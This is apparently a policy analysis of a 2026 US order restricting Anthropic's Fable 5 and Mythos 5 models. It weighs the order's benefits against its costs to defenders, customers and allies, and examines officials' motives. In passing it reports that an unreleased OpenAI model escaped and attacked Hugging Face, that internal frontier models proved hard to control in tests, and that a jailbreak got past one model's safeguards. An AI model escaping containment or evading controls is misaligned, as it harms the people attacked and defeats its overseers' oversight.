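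Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws in one release. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Early access therefore helps most when the software's owner has staff to make repairs. Money and reviewers would help volunteer projects more than another month's delay. Anthropic later offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, which pay for the use of its models but not directly for people's time.

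Project Glasswing is a poor argument for the June order in particular. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by letting them use the model while attackers could not. The order took Mythos 5 away from those defenders for two weeks, which interrupted the work that a delay is supposed to allow.

### The security experts' letter

Stamos organised the security experts' open letter against the controls and addressed it to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Fortune (2026) reported about 100 signatories on June 15, from companies such as Nvidia, Adobe and Google. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 a day later. The signatories argued that the reported jailbreak only allowed a review of code for security flaws, that other models could do the same review, and that the government was taking the best tools from defenders while adversaries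 were advancing rapidly. Stamos told Axios that the order had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

The letter's claim that other models were just as good is hard to reconcile with its claim that blocking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 hurt defenders. If equally good models were available, neither attackers nor defenders lost much when the government blocked these two. The signatories could reply that defenders find it harder to switch. An industry executive quoted by SC Media said that policy binds defenders but not attackers. A hospital may need months to approve a new supplier, and may never approve a Chinese one, while a criminal can change models the same day.

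The letter is more convincing about Mythos 5 than about Fable 5. It described Fable 5's safeguards as a joke among security workers on launch day, and CyberScoop reports that people could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks. Losing access to Fable 5 therefore could not have disrupted defenders' security work much. Mythos 5 had no such limits, and on Stamos's account no model outside the Mythos family could fully replace it. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore hurt defenders more than restricting Fable 5 did, and it hindered attackers less because Anthropic had never offered them the model. The government restored access to Mythos 5 first, which fits this assessment.

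But open access also helps attackers. Krikorian argues that openness has consistently favoured defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated, but the backlog of patches shows that defenders can find flaws faster than they fix them, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, which leaves projects less time to fix it. In an open-source project, the fix itself can be a clue, since anyone can read it before most users have installed it.

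The balance also depends on the defender. Woodward and Rogoyski expect well-resourced organisations to gain from AI, but expect those with old systems and few staff to face stronger attackers without being able to use the new defences. If a small water company has nobody to run the model, open access would not help it defend itself but could help an attacker.

Developers can give defenders some of a model's benefits without releasing it to everyone. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. They cannot prompt the model directly, for instance to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model. A customer who submitted someone else's code would still learn where its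 flaws were, so Anthropic has to check who its customers are. OpenAI similarly planned to release Astra broadly while limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A government that allows such exceptions loses much less defensive work than one that shuts a model down completely.

By late August OpenAI had warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread "in the coming months". OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urges decisive action to fix old weaknesses in that time. A restriction can give defenders slightly longer, but they still have to fix the weaknesses.

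### The model inside the company

Restricting a model's release doesn't stop its developer from using it. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but used both models "heavily" for coding, AI agent work and generating data, so a government ban on its release would have changed nothing. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of the risk, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

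By November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

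A model kept inside a company can still cause harm. Staff can use it to build a more dangerous successor. A thief who copies its weights gets a version without the classifiers that run on the company's servers. The model can also escape, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did before it attacked Hugging Face in July. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies deploy their models, which is where the OpenAI failure occurred.

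In the test, *p* is only the risk that the release adds, but an expert asked how dangerous a model is may give the total risk from both internal use and release. Suppose this total is 1 in 1,000 and 40% of it comes from internal use. Then *p* is 6 in 10,000, and the avoided loss falls from $100 million to $60 million. After 70% substitution, $18 million is left, which is less than the $20 million of lost defence, so the restriction would do slightly more harm than good even if it had no other costs.

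A release ban can still reduce misuse by outsiders, because fewer people can use a model that stays inside one company, and the company can watch them more closely.

Some proposals would address internal use directly. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Disclosure would not stop a model from escaping, but officials would learn about models that a restriction on release does not cover.

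## What does a restriction cost users, allies and the restricting country?

The basic test compares a restriction's benefit with its cost, *C*, for which the earlier example used an invented figure of $60 million. The June order could have provided a real figure, but hardly anyone measured what it cost. Most accounts describe the disruption or predict what customers and governments would do next, and the predicted losses are far larger than the documented ones.

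### Users and customers

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Customers who used the models through major cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order bound Anthropic and the platforms had no other source for the models. Some firms had built the models into their production work, which stopped mid-task. Companies usually plan for supplier failures, but their plans did not cover a withdrawal that the law required and the supplier could not fix.

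Woodward and Rogoyski do not estimate the hours or money lost. The total for Fable 5 was probably modest. The model had been public for three days, too short a time for customers to come to depend on it, as Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter argues in *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Customers could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the Glasswing partners had worked with Mythos models since April and had more to lose.

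Companies that never used either model may also face compliance costs. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Companies that set up such checks may well keep them after the order ends.

Anthropic's own losses from the order are hard to separate from the effects of other events. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But a prospectus lists possible risks, so the warning is not evidence of actual losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company's huge growth slowed in the third quarter,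 though he expected it to pick up again in the fourth. Fable 5 returned on July 1, the first day of the third quarter, so the order could have contributed to the slowdown only through customers who stayed away afterwards. Mowshowitz does not name the order as a cause.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used a financial model to estimate the damage to Anthropic's value. When the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of that value from about $627 billion to about $720 billion and kept its median estimate near $1.1 trillion. It concluded that half to three-quarters of the damage to the pessimistic estimate would disappear. These figures are one forecaster's view of how much the order mattered to investors and don't measure actual losses.

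### Allied governments

The order came three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian in France. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the time, the EU was about to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on supplies of AI chips and critical minerals, according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). The European Commission accepted that serious risks from AI could justify restrictions, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said they should not discriminate against trusted partners.

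President Emmanuel Macron of France called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models could be cut off suddenly, and promised more money for French AI. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

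British politicians were more divided. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat said that Britain "cannot continue like this and remain sovereign", The Stack reported. But in a House of Lords debate on June 16, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer saw no hidden agenda. He said the US government had acted urgently on a security flaw under existing law, and that American companies had lost access too. Lord Tarassenko proposed a British model that would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", and the minister offered to raise the idea with her department. She had said earlier that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, mostly in hardware. She wanted Britain to make technologies that other countries could not do without, so that it would have some leverage if one of them cut off its access to models.

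At Evian the G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, partly to strengthen those partners' cyber defences, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that they also agreed to share data and work towards common standards for assessing models. Accounts differ on whether they discussed the order. Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, states that the leaders did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Nine days later, the US government eased the ban for a list of organisations, all of them American.

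Britain later lost access again, without any publicly known government order. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before the model's release on September 1, but gave comparable American organisations access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Anthropic gave no public reason, and that same month it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5. The British institute did test Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic was not steadily withdrawing access from allies.

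A week before the order, the US government showed that it understood the allies' worry. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on June 5, directs national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that their personnel depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then compelled Anthropic to impose on allies the kind of cutoff that no vendor was supposed to be able to impose on the United States. A government that cares only about its own security could hold both positions, but it would struggle to tell its allies that they are exaggerating the danger of depending on someone else's model.

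### Whether customers moved to other suppliers

The most serious predicted harm to the United States is that foreign customers will stop trusting American AI. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Alvin Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the market responded almost at once. The day after the order, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. Japan's Sakana soon advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

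Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train, so Z.ai must have been close to releasing it when the order came. The order gave these suppliers a better sales pitch and removed a competitor for 18 days. Tom's Hardware noted that GLM-5.2 led the available models partly because Fable 5 was switched off.

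Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the following Monday. But investors were responding to a new model as well as to the order, and the shares had gained over 800% since January.

Usage data show that the move to Chinese models began long before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That is an average rise of roughly three percentage points a month, so a further three points in July would not have been evidence that the order had an effect. Gordon found that Chinese companies' models held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order, too early for many customers to have reacted.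 OpenRouter also attracts developers who switch models easily, unlike banks or ministries.

Price explains much of the surge in Chinese models. According to Gordon, a million output tokens (words or parts of words) cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about fourteen times as much. OODA Loop reports that GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much as Claude Opus 4.8 on some tasks, though American customers worried about Z.ai's ties to the Chinese government. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* likewise attributes the surge to businesses trying to reduce costs.

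Several analysts nevertheless expect the order to speed up the change. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, took this view in its July 2026 analysis *Fable of the Mythos Saga: Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China*. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite the analysis for its warning that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models, so customers who switch to them may only exchange one dependence for another. James Lewis writes in his essay for CEPA that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere, but he gives no figures.

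Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that companies and governments would explore non-American models until the United States explained how it approves frontier models. Exploring other models takes much less effort than switching to them. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, in which case Anthropic would lose a customer but Japan would still be using an American supplier.

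Attempts to build national alternatives also bring business to American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. To show that the order drove customers away, an analyst would need to compare foreign and American customers of the same companies before and after June. If foreign customers left faster than American customers did, and faster than they had in the spring, the order would be a likely cause.

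### Foreign researchers

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using models that some of them had helped build. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a ban excludes most engineers at American AI companies, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This overstates the number excluded, since many people born abroad have become US citizens. But even a minority of staff can be hard to replace if it includes the people who maintain the model.

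Researchers might respond by leaving or by never coming. In the Lords debate, one peer asked what Britain was doing to attract researchers worried by the US government's actions, and the minister pointed to visas and access to computing power. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had already fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in 2025 alone, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The order cannot have caused that decline, but it gave foreign researchers another reason to hesitate.

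### Encryption and satellite navigation

People who argue that a restriction mainly hurts the country that imposes it usually cite the US controls on encryption in the 1990s. Those controls failed as encryption methods spread, and American companies pressed for an end to rules that limited their sales. Knowledge of how to build AI models also spreads, through papers and researchers who change jobs. Rivals can even train their own models on the answers of a model served online, which Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of doing.

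A foreign customer who obtained encryption software in the 1990s could keep using it whatever the US government later decided, whereas a customer of an online model loses access as soon as the developer switches it off. So although the encryption precedent supports the prediction that rivals will eventually catch up, it is a poor guide to how customers behave when a government can cut them off immediately.

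The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a precedent for restricting a technology that allies rely on. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, that possibility was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems. Together, China's BeiDou, Europe's Galileo and Russia's restored GLONASS network cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States, because no promise of continued access was fully credible.

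The comparison with GPS has limits. GPS was a single government system, while several American companies sell competing models, and customers can switch between them without building their own. Switching helps when an order covers one company, as in June, but not if the government restricts them all. Frontier models also fall behind within months, while a satellite system stays useful for years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so an ally that wanted its own would have to spend more each year to keep up.

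Allies are therefore more likely to build something weaker and cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight models on its own computers for sensitive work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This would protect it against a sudden loss of service but wouldn't give it the best models. American companies would lose some government business but could keep most other customers. The rival satellite systems took years to build, so the lack of a visible exodus by December does not refute the prediction.

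### Whether the price was worth paying

Defenders of the order can reply that 18 days without a new model is a minor loss if the danger was real. The National (2026) reported that Uljan Sharka, who leads the Italian AI company Domyn, did not blame Trump and said US officials "were pushed and forced to take action" by Anthropic's own claims about its models. Allies would also benefit from the restriction, since an attack on banks or power grids could spread beyond the US.

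The reply works well for lost service, which ends when the model returns. Lost trust can last much longer, and it can be expensive even when the loss is too small to show up in market data. Suppose, with invented figures, that foreign customers spend $50 billion a year on American models and that the order leads them to take 1% of it elsewhere for one year. American companies lose $500 million in sales and, at a profit margin of 20%, $100 million in profit, which raises the cost of the restriction from $60 million to $160 million. In the earlier example with substitutes and lost defence, a possible catastrophe costing $300 billion made the restriction worth $70 million, which no longer justifies it. A possible loss of $1 trillion still does, because the benefit is then $280 million.

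Clear rules would prevent some of this disruption. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research company FAR.AI, called the government's approach "very ad hoc" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Published criteria would help customers judge which models they might lose, and exemptions agreed in advance could let allied governments and foreign employees keep their access. Advance notice would let customers move their work, but in a real emergency it would also give attackers time to use the model before it went offline.

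In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls for a legal framework to replace improvised controls. He says other countries must choose between models they could lose at any time and alternatives a step behind. A fair procedure would make a sudden loss less likely, but it would do less to reduce dependence, because Washington would still control access.

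## Do national restrictions serve aims other than preventing catastrophe?

Governments have reasons to control who may use a frontier model even when no catastrophe threatens. Officials could use that control to punish a company, help its competitors, keep a lead over China, ration a strategic asset or influence models' answers. A developer could also exaggerate the danger for publicity or commercial advantage, and officials might then act on its warnings in good faith.

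Critics have offered all of these explanations for the restrictions of 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some frontier models may warrant export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration had repeatedly weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. He questioned whether "objective national security concerns or something else" had driven the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

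### Why motive matters

Under the basic test, whether a restriction is right does not depend on the official's motive. If an official bans a model out of spite and the ban happens to prevent an attack on a power grid, the people who would have lost power are just as well off as if the official had meant to protect them. A sincere official can still misjudge the danger or deprive defenders of models they could have used.

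Motive matters because governments often keep their evidence secret, so outsiders have to decide how much to infer from the restriction itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a government restricts 80 of them. If it also restricts 45 of the 900 harmless models (5%), a restricted model has a 64% chance of being dangerous. If it instead restricts 360 of the harmless models (40%), because it dislikes their developers or wants something from them, the chance falls to 18%. Such a government may still have sound evidence about a particular model, but outsiders have less reason to trust its judgment without seeing that evidence.

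Officials' motives also help predict how they will use their power next. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. An official who fears cyberattacks would reimpose them after a serious jailbreak, while one who wants to discipline a critic might reimpose them after the company publishes an essay the official dislikes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

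The argument that the government used restrictions to punish Anthropic begins with a dispute over a military contract. In late 2025 the Defense Department told the company to permit all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its limits on use but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, and barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before applied the label to an American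 business.

In August Judge Rita Lin struck the label down, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. She thought several facts were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that an official wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Days before applying the label, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models because they were essential to national security, and his department kept negotiating with the company after applying it.

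In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk label on Anthropic, issued under a different law. The majority held that the Department of War reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses that the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

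Neither court ruled on the June order, which came from a different department and concerned misuse by outsiders. But Lin's findings are strong evidence that senior officials had used a national security power to punish Anthropic less than four months before that order. The appeals court's ruling weakens that evidence, but only with respect to a fear about military contracts.

Hegseth connected the two episodes himself. The day after the order, he wrote on X that his department had thrown Anthropic out for good and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that even if the jailbreak was a legitimate concern, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta" (*How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*, 2026).

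Hegseth's post is evidence that he welcomed the order, but not that he caused it. Relations had also been improving. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos in its hacking operations, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense that the rest of the government was quietly retreating from the Pentagon's position.

Lin's ruling includes a useful test for mixed motives. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for an official act, the government must show that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have. A similar test for the June letter is whether Lutnick would have sent the same letter to a company on good terms with the administration.

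### The official account

Officials say Anthropic left them no choice. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". According to Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that anyone who linked the order to the Pentagon dispute was wrong. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its response had destroyed trust. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

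A company that refuses to fix a dangerous product is a good target for a restriction, but it matters what fix officials asked for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in June that Anthropic could quickly block one technique for bypassing its safeguards but could not promise that nobody would find another. He thought officials might not know the difference. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass. If those accounts are right, Anthropic refused a demand that no developer could meet.

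Events before the launch are better evidence of a sincere security worry. Officials had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them foreign. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. A source close to Anthropic said it had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. This makes it less likely that the order was purely revenge, but it also suggests that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order, and perhaps not the main one.

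The quick reversal also supports the official account. Sacks had said that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and it did so once the company trained its new classifier. Officials who wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept the order in place while the company prepared to go public. However, a short punishment can still work, and Anthropic did promise officials much more than a fix for the jailbreak. The government also had its own reason to settle quickly, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The reversal is therefore good evidence that officials did not want to destroy Anthropic, but only weak evidence that they did not want to discipline it.

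### How officials treated OpenAI

The day after the order, The Information reported that the White House did not plan to extend the controls to other companies. According to Digital Today, an official said the reason for the order was Anthropic's refusal to fix the vulnerabilities. On June 22, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why OpenAI was free to release its model and Anthropic was not.

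One benchmark is not enough to show that two models are equally dangerous, and reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. OpenAI had also intended the release for security companies and researchers. But Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, so the intended users do not explain the difference.

Officials then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Lutnick called Altman and advised against even a limited launch until other agencies had approved it, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, which draws on The Information. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so the request is the best evidence that officials were worried about what the models could do.

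Officials spent weeks in talks with OpenAI and made a request, but they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and threatened it with criminal penalties. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation: GPT-5.6 was not yet public, so officials had time to negotiate. The two cases suggest that officials intervened because they feared the models' hacking ability, and that distrust of Anthropic made them harsher. If so, Lin's question counts against the government, since it might have restricted a friendlier company's model but probably not in the same way.

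Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that, after the request to OpenAI, Sacks himself warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". His positions are consistent if the June order was an exceptional response to a refusal. Mowshowitz had already complained that Sacks usually argued against putting safety first, except when putting it first hurt Anthropic.

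### Amazon's interests

The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing power, and sold its models to cloud customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak on June 11 during a call that White House officials had scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's.

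Amazon develops its own models too, so it could gain from a rival's trouble, but it stood to lose far more directly from a ban on a company it partly owned. Its warning is therefore more likely to be sincere, though it could still be mistaken or misunderstood. Mowshowitz guessed that officials had taken Jassy's general worry as a sign that this one jailbreak was serious.

OpenAI and Google benefited from 18 days without competition from Fable 5, but this is not evidence that they sought the order. OpenAI also lost part of its advantage when officials delayed its own model. In their reconstruction of the week, Herrera and Nolan describe no rival asking for the controls.

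### China and the control of a strategic asset

If the administration's main aim had been to stay ahead of China, its chip policy would be hard to explain. It was loosening export controls on advanced chips, which Chinese companies need to train and run their own models, while barring close allies from using Anthropic's models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the combination "baffling", according to Just Security. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the order also undercut a programme that Trump had created in 2025 to sell American AI systems to allies.

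Different officials may have had different aims. The NSA could have worried about Chinese access to Mythos while others promoted chip sales. If officials feared that Chinese companies would copy the model by collecting its answers, they would have a reason to restrict suspected Chinese users, but not a British bank.

The evidence fits somewhat better with a wish to control a strategic asset. Officials chose who could use Mythos 5 when they eased the order, and they approved OpenAI's first customers. Fortune (2026) reported a written statement, made after the controls ended, that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. OpenAI then suggested giving the government a 5% stake in the company, worth about $42.6 billion, to ease tensions, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. But the proposal was OpenAI's,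 and officials stopped choosing the users of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks, though they kept the option of doing so again.

### Influence over what models say

The essay *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the possibility that an authoritarian government could hold a model back until it describes the world in a way the government approves. Members of the Trump administration have complained about AI companies' politics. Hegseth promised in January that his department's AI "will not be woke" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*). Trump called Anthropic a woke company when he barred it from federal work.

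However, the one technical change Anthropic disclosed in June concerned a way of finding software flaws. The essay argues that only publishing the models and their training process could prove that nobody had tampered with them. A weaker check is possible for Fable 5, because anyone who saved its answers to political questions before the order could have asked the same questions in July and compared the answers. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI made its changes before the public had a version to compare.

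Officials can also influence speech without asking for any change. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected expression. In the Pentagon case, 38 employees of AI companies told the court that the government's actions could chill professional debate about the technology, including its potential for catastrophic misuse. If developers are afraid to publish what their models can do, officials will have less evidence when a model really is dangerous.

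### Developers who exaggerate the danger

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the June order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". According to the essay on dangerous models, a ban is also excellent marketing, because customers will want a product the government considers too powerful to sell.

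Anthropic's behaviour in June fits this explanation badly. It had recently filed to sell shares, it lost its best product, and it argued that the jailbreak was minor. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos independently, so the evidence for the model's abilities doesn't depend on Anthropic's word alone. A company can still believe its own warnings and profit from them, so it makes sense to test its claims.

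Sacks also relied on those warnings in June, writing that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon. He may have changed his mind when Mythos appeared in April, but the same warnings cannot be both fearmongering and good grounds for an order. Asking for regulation also does not commit a company to accepting every form of it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had encouraged heavy regulation but still opposed the order.

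### Four tests of motive

Outsiders cannot read officials' minds, but they can check what officials do:

- **Do officials treat similar models alike?** Selective treatment suggests a grudge or a favourite.
- **Does the measure fit the stated danger?** A measure that misses the people who could cause the harm probably has another purpose.
- **Has someone independent seen the evidence?** Officials can keep secrets from the public and still show them to a judge or an outside expert.
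- **Have officials said what would end the restriction?** Without stated terms, they can keep asking for more.

China's draft export controls are a useful comparison because they are general rules rather than an order against one company. On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future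 of Chinese AI* (2026).

| Test | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models alike? | No: GPT-5.5-Cyber stayed available | Partly: officials intervened again, but more gently | On paper, yes: it lists technologies, not companies |
| Fits the danger? | Poorly: it barred foreigners but not American criminals | Better: few users had access during testing | Partly: it limits deployment abroad but eases open-source exports |
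| Independent review? | One expert, whom Anthropic chose | Only government testers | No claim yet about a particular model |
| Terms for ending it? | None in the first letter; Sacks named one the next day | No published criteria | A licensing procedure, still in draft |

The Fable 5 order does worst on the tests, but its failures do not establish a motive. Haste and inexperience could also explain them, and Ball said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

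The Chinese draft has a better procedure, but its purpose is also mixed. Exempting online access could be a sensible safety rule because developers keep control of the model. Easing exports of open-source models is harder to explain on safety grounds, but it makes sense if China also wants its models to spread. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes fear on both sides, with Chinese leaders worried that the United States could use Chinese models to attack China's networks.

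### Chinese models in American companies

The Republican chairs of two House committees also combined security with industrial policy in a report published on November 20, 2026. They found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

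The security concern is reasonable for a power company, since a model could contain hidden flaws that its operators would struggle to find. Supporting American alternatives also gives companies other models to use. But the same measures would protect American developers from cheaper competitors, and MacCarthy compares a possible ban to the high tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the US market. A ban on use would also do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, because an attacker could still download the weights.

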